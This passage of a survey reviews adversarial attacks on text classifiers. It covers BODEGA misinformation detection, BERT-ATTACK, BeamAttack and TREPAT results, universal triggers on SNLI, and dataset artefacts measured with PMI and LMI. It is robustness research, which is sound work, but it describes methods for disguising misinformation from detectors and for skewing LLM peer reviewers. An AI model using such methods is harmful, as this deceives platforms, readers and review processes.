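Most of the results so far come from film reviews, tweets and short news items. Przybyła and colleagues tested eight attacks on more varied material, including full news articles and Wikipedia passages, using their BODEGA benchmark. Other researchers have since run newer attacks on the same tasks. Together, the results show how much attacks can differ between kinds of text. They are less informative about the effect of register, the style of language that belongs to a setting such as newswire or social media, because the tasks also differ in length, labels and test data.

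### Four misinformation tasks

In every BODEGA task, the classifier labels texts as credible or non-credible. The average lengths below come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

| Task | Text | Average words | What "non-credible" means | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | News article | 709 | The outlet is hyperpartisan | 400 articles |
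| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | 24 | The sentence uses a propaganda technique | 416 sentences from articles not used in training |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | 41 | The evidence refutes the claim | 405 pairs |
| Rumours | Twitter thread | 320 | The first post is a rumour | 415 threads about an event not used in training |

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, count only 314 words per news article and 146 per thread. The tasks rank in the same order by length in both sets of figures.

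The labels come from different kinds of judgement. Journalists rated the news outlets, so every article from a hyperpartisan outlet counts as non-credible, regardless of its content. For propaganda, professional annotators marked 14 techniques, such as flag-waving, in 371 newspaper articles, and a sentence counts as non-credible if it overlaps a marked passage. A rumour is a report without a reliable source, and may later prove true. Annotators labelled the core Twitter threads by hand, and the dataset's creators then automatically added others with similar text.

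The attacker may change any part of the input, including the claim and the Wikipedia evidence in fact-checking and other users' replies in a rumour thread. Przybyła and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people can edit Wikipedia and post replies from anonymous accounts.

### The BODEGA score

Most studies fix a minimum similarity and then count successful attacks. Przybyła and colleagues argue that no single minimum suits every task, so they include similarity in the score itself. For a text x and its altered version x′,

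BODEGA(x, x′) = Con × Sem × Char.

The confusion score Con is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if it does not. The semantic score Sem comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same, and runs from 0 to 1. For longer texts it is an average over pairs of sentences. The character score is

Char = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text).

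One propaganda sentence in the test set begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and has 131 characters. A recurrent network correctly labelled it as propaganda with 94.76% confidence. BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and then changed "Despite" to "Given", after which the network labelled the sentence "no propaganda" with 54.65% confidence. This change takes six single-character edits, so Char = 1 − 6/131 = 0.954. Przybyła and colleagues do not report the semantic score for this sentence, but if it were 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.954 = 0.76. If the label had not changed, the score would be 0.

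An attack's overall score is its average score over all test texts, with failures counted as 0. An attack that rarely succeeds but barely alters the text can therefore get the same overall score as one that nearly always succeeds but alters the text heavily.

In the main tests, Con counts every changed answer, including a change from wrong to right. This matters more for propaganda than for fact checking, because BERT's F-score, which combines the share of non-credible texts it catches with the share of texts it flags that are non-credible, was only 0.64 on propaganda, compared with 0.94 on fact checking. Some of the attacks counted as successful on propaganda must have corrected the classifier's mistakes.

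An edit that changes the correct label can also score highly. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, and the evidence supported it. BERT-ATTACK changed the year to 1987. The edit replaced one character, but the evidence then refuted the claim, so the classifier's new answer was correct. This was one of the 20 highest-scoring examples that Przybyła and colleagues selected from the task to check by hand.

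### Which attack does best on each task

The table gives BODEGA scores averaged over four classifiers: a recurrent network, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. The attacks had no query limit. SCPN, the only attack in the table not described earlier, paraphrases the whole text.

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
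| BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Genetic | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| BAE | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| SememePSO | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

BERT-ATTACK ranks first on three tasks and Genetic ranks first on propaganda, but Genetic's lead there is small, and it used 887 queries per sentence compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK. The order changes more lower in the ranking. BAE falls from fourth on hyperpartisan news to seventh on propaganda, while SememePSO rises from seventh to joint fourth.

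The rank correlation between pairs of tasks ranges from 0.77 to 0.93. Ranking the attacks only by how many answers they changed, which is closer to the success rates in Asthana and colleagues' comparison, gives a wider range of 0.50 to 0.99. On both measures, the correlation is lowest between hyperpartisan news and propaganda. Both tasks use text from news articles, but their texts are the longest and the shortest in the benchmark. By the number of changed answers, the correlation is highest between fact checking, which uses encyclopaedic prose, and rumours, which uses tweets. A shared register is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for attacks to rank in a similar order on two tasks.

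Longer texts mostly take more queries to attack. BERT-ATTACK averaged 910 queries per news article and 860 per rumour thread, but only 153 per fact-checking pair. TextFooler averaged 793 on news and 62 on propaganda. Genetic needed 2,605 queries per rumour thread, the most of any attack on any task.

### Why rumours look hardest to attack

The highest score on rumour threads is 0.25, lower than the highest score on any other task in the table. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries some clue to its credibility, so an attacker has to change many of them. They also warn that tweets are unlike the well-formed sentences that BERT-ATTACK and BLEURT rely on, which may make the semantic scores unreliable. BERT-ATTACK's average semantic score is 0.42 on rumours and between 0.63 and 0.72 on the other tasks.

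A second set of tests, using targeted attacks, supports that warning. The attacker starts only from non-credible texts that the classifier has recognised and tries to make them pass as credible. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 100% of such rumours against the larger Gemma model, compared with 52% when it attacked all threads. Most of the failures in the all-threads test must therefore have come from the other threads, chiefly ordinary ones that the attacker was trying to make look like rumours. The overall score for the targeted attack was still only 0.44, because the semantic score was 0.46.

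As with Jin and colleagues' Fake News corpus, a single figure for the task depends on the mix of credible and non-credible texts in the test set. About a third of BODEGA's threads are rumours, while its news articles are split almost evenly.

### How larger classifiers fare

Attacks were up to 27% more successful on Gemma than on BERT, but the difference varies by task. The table compares BERT with the larger Gemma model, using the highest BODEGA score any attack achieved.

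| Task | All texts: BERT | All texts: Gemma 7B | Targeted: BERT | Targeted: Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The 27% is the relative increase from 0.41 to 0.52 in targeted attacks on fact checking. On hyperpartisan news, Gemma, the larger model, was far harder to attack than BERT in both kinds of test. On propaganda, which model is harder to attack depends on the texts the attacker starts from. The larger model would therefore seem more robust in a test on news alone but less robust in one on fact checking alone. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems.

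### Stronger attacks in 2024 and 2025

In CheckThat! 2024, a competition on detecting misinformation, teams attacked classifiers on these four tasks and on a fifth, COVID-19 misinformation. The classifiers were a recurrent network, BERT, and a version of RoBERTa trained on adversarial examples. The organisers withheld the RoBERTa model until the test phase.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the OpenFact team combined several attacks. One method replaces words with their neighbours in a table of word vectors, choosing the most damaging change each time. If this fails, the method runs TextFooler on the text instead. Another attack, CLARE, hides part of a text and has a language model fill the gap, so it can insert or merge words as well as replace them. CLARE was too slow for the team to run on news articles and rumour threads.

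Fazla and colleagues entered the same competition with BeamAttack and later published a fuller analysis. BeamAttack also takes its substitutes from a language model, but keeps many partly altered versions of a text at once. At each step it may replace a word, delete it or leave it unchanged. Once it has found several successful versions, it chooses the one closest to the original by BLEURT score.

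The table gives each team's BODEGA scores, using the better of OpenFact's two methods where the team ran both.

| Task | OpenFact: recurrent network | OpenFact: BERT | OpenFact: RoBERTa | BeamAttack: recurrent network | BeamAttack: BERT | BeamAttack: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Propaganda | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
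| Fact checking | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rumours | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| COVID-19 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Against BERT, rumours remained the hardest task for both teams, but against the recurrent network both scored far higher on rumours than on propaganda. Against RoBERTa, rumours were hardest for OpenFact and propaganda was hardest for BeamAttack. The hardest task therefore depends on the classifier and the attack as well as the text.

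Lewoniewski and colleagues conclude that high scores are harder to achieve on longer texts, but their own results do not support this. Hyperpartisan news has the longest texts, and they scored highest on it against all three classifiers. Fazla and colleagues claim that BeamAttack outperforms every other attack on BERT, but in their comparison it beats OpenFact on BERT only for propaganda.

On news, TextFooler scored 0.39 against BERT in the original benchmark, while OpenFact's combination of word-vector substitution and TextFooler scored 0.91, a surprisingly large improvement. Most of the gain came from the semantic score, which rose from 0.44 to 0.92. Both attacks draw near-synonyms from word vectors, so better substitutes may not fully explain the gain. Differences in how the two programs split and reassemble a long article could also affect BLEURT's comparison, though neither team tested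 this.

BeamAttack needed many queries to succeed. Against BERT, it averaged 4,328 per news article and 10,619 per rumour thread. Against RoBERTa, it needed 10,287 for a propaganda sentence of about 22 words but only 499 for a fact-checking pair twice as long, so length alone does not determine the number of queries. Lewoniewski and colleagues give no query counts for their final methods, so the two teams' scores can't be compared at equal numbers of queries.

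### Did BeamAttack's best settings depend on length and style?

Fazla and colleagues chose separate settings for each task and classifier, and conclude that the best settings depend on the classifier and on the length and writing style of the texts. One setting is how BeamAttack ranks words. It can rank them much as TextFooler does, or use LIME, which submits many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to estimate how much each word matters.

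Against BERT on fact checking, LIME scored 0.80 and the simpler ranking 0.78, but LIME needed 5,520 queries per text instead of 733. On rumours the simpler ranking did much better, with a score of 0.69 compared with 0.54 and a success rate of 90% compared with 70%. The team used LIME for BERT on news and fact checking and for RoBERTa on news, and the simpler ranking in the other twelve cases.

These comparisons are weak evidence about style. Fazla and colleagues tuned the settings on samples of 10 to 50 texts, and in a sample of ten, the difference between 70% and 90% is two texts. They also ran LIME with 500 altered copies per text instead of the usual 5,000, which they say may have affected longer texts. The simpler ranking could suit a long, informal thread because of its length, its informality, or neither.

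The number of versions kept at each step also varied with the classifier. For fact checking, it was 10 against BERT and 60 against RoBERTa on the same texts. Fazla and colleagues found that robust classifiers needed a wider search, which raised the success rate but produced poorer text.

### What readers made of the altered texts

Przybyła and colleagues checked 80 successful adversarial examples by hand, the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores on each task. All were produced by running BERT-ATTACK against the recurrent network. They judged that the original label might no longer apply to one of the 20 news articles, none of the propaganda sentences, five of the fact-checking pairs and eight of the rumour threads.

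The differences reflect what each label depends on. An article about Aleppo kept its message when the attack changed "east" to "south" in one sentence, because hundreds of other words remained. The propaganda classifier relied on style, so the attack could fool it by changing "homes" to "houses". In fact checking, harmless changes to punctuation often fooled the classifier, but so did changes to names and numbers that made the claim false. Changing the first post of a rumour thread could alter the whole thread's meaning, because the replies rarely repeat its content.

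These 80 were the best examples from one attack against the weakest classifier, so the original label probably remained correct less often in the rest. When the competition's organisers had readers judge a sample of the entries, the results were much worse. Only 11% of OpenFact's examples preserved the meaning, although their automatic semantic scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. Of BeamAttack's examples, 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

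All of the BeamAttack examples in that check came from fact checking, and 96% of them targeted RoBERTa. BeamAttack fooled RoBERTa on every fact-checking text, so if the 7% is representative, only about 7 in 100 attacks both fooled it and preserved the meaning. The figure can't be applied to news articles, where one odd word matters less. A language model is a risky source of substitutes because it can produce words that fit the grammar but change the meaning. One of BeamAttack's heaviest edits, for example, replaced "together" with "pants" in a claim about a band that "stopped being together".

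Lewoniewski and colleagues also examined some of their own changes individually. About half introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a professional maid, and about a quarter negated the original. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. They point out that many of their texts have several sentences, so a change that ruins one sentence can leave most of the text's content intact.

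### The same tasks with 50 queries

Social media platforms are unlikely to let one user submit thousands of versions of a post. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion estimate that platforms allow 10 to 100 posts a day, so they set a limit of 50 queries per text. Their attack, TREPAT, has a language model rewrite each fragment of a text, splits the rewrites into separate changes, and combines the changes that most reduce the classifier's confidence. A simpler version submits the rewritten fragments as they are.

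Because they used the BODEGA tasks, their results can be compared with those of BERT-ATTACK without a limit. The table gives the percentage of BERT's answers that each attack changed.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries | Simpler TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96 | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Propaganda | 70 | 35 | 39 | 56 |
| Fact checking | 77 | 31 | 44 | 64 |
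| Rumours | 44 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

With a limit of 50 queries, news goes from the easiest task for BERT-ATTACK to the hardest, because ranking the words uses up every query before the attack can change anything. With the words in random order instead, the attack fooled BERT on 11% of the articles. Unlike the earlier comparisons of query limits, this one keeps the attack, the tasks and the type of classifier the same, and the tasks' order of difficulty still changes.

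Rewriting works better on long texts because the language model proposes changes without querying the classifier. Its advantage is smaller on propaganda, where a sentence is short enough for BERT-ATTACK to search. The simpler version changes more of the classifier's answers on every task, but its rewrites are less similar to the original text. On propaganda its character score was only 0.46, and its BODEGA score was lower than BERT-ATTACK's.

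Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack in 350 cases. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT better at preserving meaning in 64% of propaganda cases, 66% of fact-checking cases, 69% of rumours and 75% of news articles. They judged it more natural in only 40% of fact-checking cases, partly because its language model repeated information. The linguists were choosing between two altered texts, so these figures do not measure how many of the texts kept their correct label.

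### Academic text

Academic writing has received much less attention. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested language models that act as automated peer reviewers and found that manipulating a paper's text can distort their assessments. Unlike the outcomes in the rest of this literature, a review is an overall assessment with no single correct label, so researchers have to measure how far an attack shifts it and decide how large a shift matters.

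Researchers can't convert such a shift into an attack success rate, because a one-point change on a rating scale might decide whether a borderline paper is accepted but make no difference to a weak one. A language model may also review the same unaltered paper differently on a second attempt, as Lan and colleagues found with repeated requests to a decision model. Researchers therefore have to compare the shift with this variation.

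The peer-review results are therefore a reason to distrust automated reviewers, but they do not show how well a word substitution attack would work against a classifier that sorts articles by field. Each article would have a correct label, and the attacker would have to deal with technical terms that have no equivalent in film reviews. There is little direct evidence on attacks against such classifiers.

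### Is formal text harder to attack?

The BODEGA results are mixed on whether formal text is easier to attack than informal text. With no query limit, the eight original attacks did worst on rumour threads, the only informal texts among the four tasks, which suggests that formal text is easier to attack. But against the recurrent network, both OpenFact and BeamAttack scored higher on rumour threads than on propaganda sentences from newspapers. With 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK fooled BERT on 5% of the threads and none of the news articles. Scores also vary widely among the more formal tasks, with OpenFact's scores against BERT ranging from 0.68 on propaganda to 0.91 on hyperpartisan news.

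Some news texts are informal. One hyperpartisan article in the corpus calls Fox's coverage "Faux 'news'" and later uses cruder language, while its credible counterpart is an ordinary news report. The classifier receives no outside facts, so it has to recognise the outlet's style. It has therefore learned to detect register, among other things, and an edit may fool it by making an article sound more neutral.

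Fazla and colleagues found that when BeamAttack changed a single word in a propaganda sentence, every part of speech stayed the same in 58% of the cases they analysed, the highest share of any task. Substitutions in rumour threads more often changed several parts of speech. The researchers suggest that a grammatical replacement is harder to find in informal threads full of links and user names. But some of the difference comes from the software that labels parts of speech. It split one web address into five items, so replacing the address with a full stop looked like a large grammatical change.

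Przybyła, McGill and Saggion came closest to an experiment on register when they tried six different instructions to the language model in TREPAT. These included a plain request to rephrase and requests for more formal and less formal versions. The table gives the BODEGA scores for those three on 400 development texts per task, averaged over the classifiers.

| Task | Rephrase | More formal | Less formal |
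|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.142 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| Propaganda | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| Fact checking | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| Rumours | 0.131 | 0.149 | 0.130 |

Less formal rewrites worked best on the three tasks with journalistic or encyclopaedic text, and more formal rewrites worked best on the Twitter threads. The gaps are small, but on each task the best instruction also beat the three not shown. Moving a text away from its usual register may introduce wording that was rare in the classifier's training data, much as rare words do. In that case, a mismatch between the attack and the corpus would matter more than formality itself. However, the experiment varied the style of the edits but not the register of the original texts.

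No known study varies the register of the original texts while keeping the task the same. Researchers could do this by preparing a formal and an informal version of each text in a reliably labelled set, keeping the two versions about the same length, and having readers confirm that the label still applies. Training and attacking the same type of classifier on both versions would then show the effect of register. In BODEGA, the Twitter threads differ from the news articles in other ways too. They are half as long on average, the classifier has to judge the source of a report instead of the outlet, and it is tested on a news event absent from the training data. Any of these differences could explain a gap in scores that looks like an effect of informal language.

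## Accidental cues in a dataset that look like properties of an attack

Attack results can also differ between corpora because of how people collected the texts. A dataset artefact is a cue that predicts the label in one corpus because of how that corpus was collected, not because of what the label means. Suppose a set of film reviews covers many bad horror films and few good ones. A classifier trained on these reviews will learn to associate "horror" with a negative verdict. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure its effect on the prediction, identifies "horror" as important and replaces it with "terror", which changes the prediction to positive. After many such cases, researchers might conclude that TextFooler works by replacing frightening words, or that film reviews are easy to attack. Neither conclusion would hold for a set with as many good horror films as bad ones, because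 "horror" would not predict the label there.

A cue in the dataset can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. If the classifier relies on a name with no near-synonyms, a word substitution attack may have no replacement for it, and the attack's success rate will be low.

### Measuring how strongly a word signals a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

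PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ]

In an invented corpus of 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, "horror" appears in 40 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. The word and the negative label therefore occur together in 4% of all reviews. If they were unrelated, the expected figure would be 5% × 50% = 2.5%. The ratio of the actual figure to the expected one is 1.6, and its natural logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is 0.47. For the positive label, the ratio is 0.4 and the PMI is −0.92.

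Pointwise mutual information (PMI) favours rare words. If "lighthouse" appears in four negative reviews and no positive ones, its PMI with the negative label is 0.69, higher than that of "horror", which appears in 40 negative reviews and 10 positive ones. But four reviews could easily be a coincidence. One correction, used in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), is to add 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The counts become 140 and 110 for "horror" and 104 and 100 for "lighthouse", so "horror" ranks higher.

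Another correction is local mutual information (LMI), which Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, use to find frequent cues. It multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

The logarithm is the PMI written in another way. "Horror" scores 0.04 × 0.47 = 0.019 and "lighthouse" only 0.004 × 0.69 = 0.003.

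LMI can err in the opposite direction. *AmbiFC* (2021), which introduces a fact-checking corpus, reports that some phrases have a high LMI merely because they are frequent. In Schuster and colleagues' list for FEVER, a corpus of claims to check against Wikipedia, "to be" ranks above "unable to" as a sign of a refuted claim. Yet only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to".

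Neither measure can show that a word is an artefact. "Superb" would score highly in any set of film reviews because it expresses the reviewer's verdict, so someone has to judge whether a word is linked to a label because of what the label means or because of how the dataset was collected.

### One-word triggers on SNLI

The cues in SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs based on image captions, are unusually well documented. Crowdworkers read a caption (the premise) and were asked to write three new sentences (hypotheses): one that is definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that is definitely not true (contradiction).

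Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers often made an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence they tended to add a purpose or a cause, and for a contradiction they used a word such as "nobody" or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts any other activity. Cats are common in contradictions, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

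As a result, a classifier can often predict the label without the caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier must be combining many weak cues, because each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in at most 3.2% of them.

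Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that attacks exploit the same cues. A universal trigger is a word or phrase that changes the classifier's answer on many texts when the attacker adds it to them, without substituting any of their original words. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the" and uses the classifier's gradients to find replacements that would make the wrong label more likely across a batch of texts. It keeps the best one and repeats.

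Wallace and colleagues added a single trigger word to the front of each SNLI hypothesis. They searched for triggers with two classifiers, ESIM and DA, and also tested them on a version of DA not used in the search. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five best triggers for each label.

| Correct label | Accuracy before (range) | Fall: ESIM | Fall: DA | Fall: unseen version of DA |
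|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89–91% | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80–85% | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 85–86% | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

Wallace and colleagues then ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its PMI with each label and checked where the triggers ranked. All ten triggers that push predictions towards contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. The match was weaker for the other labels. Eight of ten neutral triggers were in the top 2%, but only five of ten entailment triggers were in the top 5%.

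A match between triggers and cues could still be a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues also tested cues directly. They added words with a high PMI for contradiction to entailment pairs, without any search. DA's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Counting words in the training data was therefore almost as effective as the gradient search, whose best trigger lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 0.06%. Someone who knew only the search result could easily attribute most of that drop to the search algorithm.

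The result for "tv" is better evidence than the result for "no". Adding "no" to "Animals are outdoors" produces a sentence that contradicts a caption about dogs in a field, so the classifier would be right to change its answer. Wallace and colleagues report no human check of the labels for these pairs. Adding "tv" does not negate the sentence, yet it reduced accuracy even further.

Contradiction pairs may look robust in the table because of another shortcut. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't increase the overlap in a particular pair. An attack that copied words from each caption might do much better.

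In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) found triggers without any training data. They generated artificial texts that a classifier strongly associates with each label. Triggers from generated hypotheses alone worked about as well as those from full pairs. "Zebras", for example, cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.5%. They suggest that a label with fewer artefacts is harder to attack, which is plausible, but the SNLI evidence covers only three labels.

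Some triggers have no such simple explanation. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models for SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying paragraph. Here, a trigger is a nonsense phrase containing a false answer that the model is meant to choose. They built 20 triggers for each type of question from words with a high PMI near correct answers. The best of these did only slightly better than the false answer alone. For "why" questions it never worked on the main model, while the trigger from the gradient search succeeded 31.6% of the time. However, the models tended to pick any phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, so a low PMI rules out a simple word cue but not every kind of shortcut.

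### Cue words in contract clauses

Results on legal text are more mixed. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal language, used as a classifier to detect unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Legal experts had labelled 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, about nine in ten of them as fair. Xu and colleagues kept all the clauses from a contract in the same data split, so the classifier couldn't benefit from training on other clauses from a test contract.

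The main aim was to make unfair clauses pass as fair. The table compares three ways to choose eight words or word pieces to insert. The gradient result is for an insertion in the middle of the clause.

| How the researchers chose the words | Examples | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| No insertion | – | 80% |
| Highest PMI with "fair" | berlin, android, organiser, pc | about 76% |
| Highest LMI with "fair" | information, payment, must, please | about 60% |
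| Gradient search | opponent, testify, unless | 17% |

PMI did so badly here because of the class imbalance. If 89.5% of clauses are fair, a word that appears only in fair clauses has a PMI of log(1/0.895), or 0.11, which is the highest possible score. Every word that never occurs in an unfair clause ties for first place, even if it occurs only once or twice. "Berlin" probably comes from a few companies' contracts. LMI breaks the ties in favour of common words.

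The PMI words also serve as a rough control for clause length. Inserting eight of these rare words causes a drop of about 4 points, so added length alone doesn't explain the 20-point drop with the LMI words. A better control would use eight words that are equally common in fair and unfair clauses.

Some of the LMI words may not be artefacts. Clauses about payment could be fair more often because of what they regulate, in which case "payment" is a weak but legitimate clue. The cue words also cause only about a third of the fall that the gradient search does. The search often returned courtroom words such as "testify" and "witness", which are probably rare in terms of service. Word counts accounted for nearly the whole effect on SNLI, but most of the effect in the contracts needs another explanation, such as the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar language.

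### Genre words, names and ratings in reviews

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers that fool a sentiment classifier on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. They excluded words with a known sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a negative review might change its correct label. The search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%, and "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy" doesn't indicate whether a film is good, and Fiennes is an actor's surname. Both words could be cues from the training reviews, but this is a guess, because Wallace and colleagues report PMI only for SNLI and SQuAD.

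Singla and colleagues' search on the same corpus produced more surnames, including "hickenlooper" and "gaghan". A name that appears in two or three reviews, all favourable, can become a sign of a positive label. Such cues are unlikely to work on reviews of restaurants or newer films.

It is harder to say whether ratings in the text are accidental cues. The labels in the Yelp corpus come from the number of stars, so a customer who writes "two stars" has stated the label. The phrase expresses the customer's verdict, but a classifier that depends on it has not learned to recognise an opinion in ordinary prose. An attack that changes "two" to "four" also changes the review's meaning. Masking all ratings before training and attacking would show how much the results depend on them.

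Contrast sets test whether a classifier relies on such cues. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes systematic gaps in corpora, such as a shortage of positive reviews of horror films. The test set usually has the same gaps as the training set, so a classifier that follows a crude rule can still score well. A contrast set fills some of these gaps with edited texts. For example, an editor would turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one but leave the word "horror" in place.

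The usual score is consistency, which *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines as the proportion of groups in which the classifier labels every text correctly. Suppose each group contains a negative review and a version edited to be positive, both with the word "horror". A classifier that labels every text containing that word as negative has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero.

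By 2023, the better sentiment classifiers no longer failed this kind of test. Besides the IMDb contrast set, Gupta and colleagues used C-IMDB, another collection of IMDb reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. The best model scored 94.5% on it, about two points below its score on ordinary test texts. The gap was larger on edited SNLI pairs, where the best model scored 82.9%, about nine points below its ordinary score. Cues such as genre words are therefore more likely to explain attacks on the small classifiers of 2019 than attacks on these later models. A classifier with a small gap may still not be robust, because attackers, unlike the people who write contrast sets, search for the worst edit.

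### Publishers, agencies and datelines in news

News corpora can contain a different kind of cue because they often label articles by publisher. In BODEGA's news task, for example, every article gets its outlet's label. Anything that identifies the outlet, such as its name, its date format or a standard closing line, then predicts the label.

News agency reports often open with the agency's name and a dateline, which gives the place the report comes from. If the genuine articles in a corpus came from agencies and the fake ones from websites without datelines, a classifier could tell them apart by the first few words. Researchers can check for this by calculating the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between agency or place names and the labels, or by training a classifier on only the first ten words of each article.

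The Fake News corpus that Jin and colleagues attacked shows one warning sign. The table gives their three classifiers' accuracy on the full test sets before any attack.

| Corpus | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 79.9% | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| IMDb | 89.7% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| AG News | 92.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Fake News | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

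Whether a news report is true depends on facts outside the text, which these classifiers could not access. They must have separated the articles by other features of the text. All three reached the same score, so those features were probably simple enough for the weakest classifier to learn.

That does not prove that an artefact is responsible. Fake articles may differ from genuine ones in style or subject, and these differences might hold elsewhere. Copies of the same article in the training and test sets could also raise the score. The 99.9% accuracy is also doubtful. It means about two errors in a test set of about 2,000 articles. Yet on the 1,000 test articles chosen for the attack, accuracy before the attack was 96.7%, 94.0% and 97.8%, or between 22 and 60 errors. The two sets of figures can't both be right if the same classifiers read the same texts in the same way.

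An accidental cue could also explain why TextFooler easily made real articles look fake but struggled to do the reverse. If agency names or datelines mark the real articles, the attack can remove the cue by replacing those words, but it can't add a dateline to a fake article because it can only swap words for near-synonyms. The difference would then be weak evidence of how hard it is to disguise false news in general, since an attacker who could insert words might make fake articles look real just as easily.

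### Telling a cue from a general weakness

**Partial-input baselines.** Researchers can train a classifier on only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label, such as the hypothesis in SNLI or a claim without its evidence. The table shows how well these classifiers performed on five corpora. *FEVEROUS* (2021) introduces a later fact-checking corpus whose evidence includes tables as well as sentences.

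| Corpus | Part of the input used | Accuracy | Most common label | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 67.0% | 34.3% | 32.7 |
| FEVER | Claim | 61.7% | 33.3% | 28.4 |
| MNLI | Hypothesis | 53.9% | 35.4% | 18.5 |
| AmbiFC | Claim | 71.7% | 68.6% | 3.1 |
| FEVEROUS | Claim | 58% | 56% | 2 |

AmbiFC has the highest accuracy in the table but one of the smallest margins, because most of its claims have the same label. The margin is therefore a better measure of a cue than accuracy is.

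A large margin does not always indicate an artefact, because the rest of the input may carry little information. On the two-label version of Liar-Plus, a fact-checking corpus, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 72.6% accuracy from the claim alone and 70.5% with the second text added. The second text is not evidence for or against the claim, so removing it does not lower accuracy. Some of BERT's 61.7% accuracy on FEVER could also come from general knowledge, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained another classifier with randomly initialised word vectors, and it still reached 54.1%.

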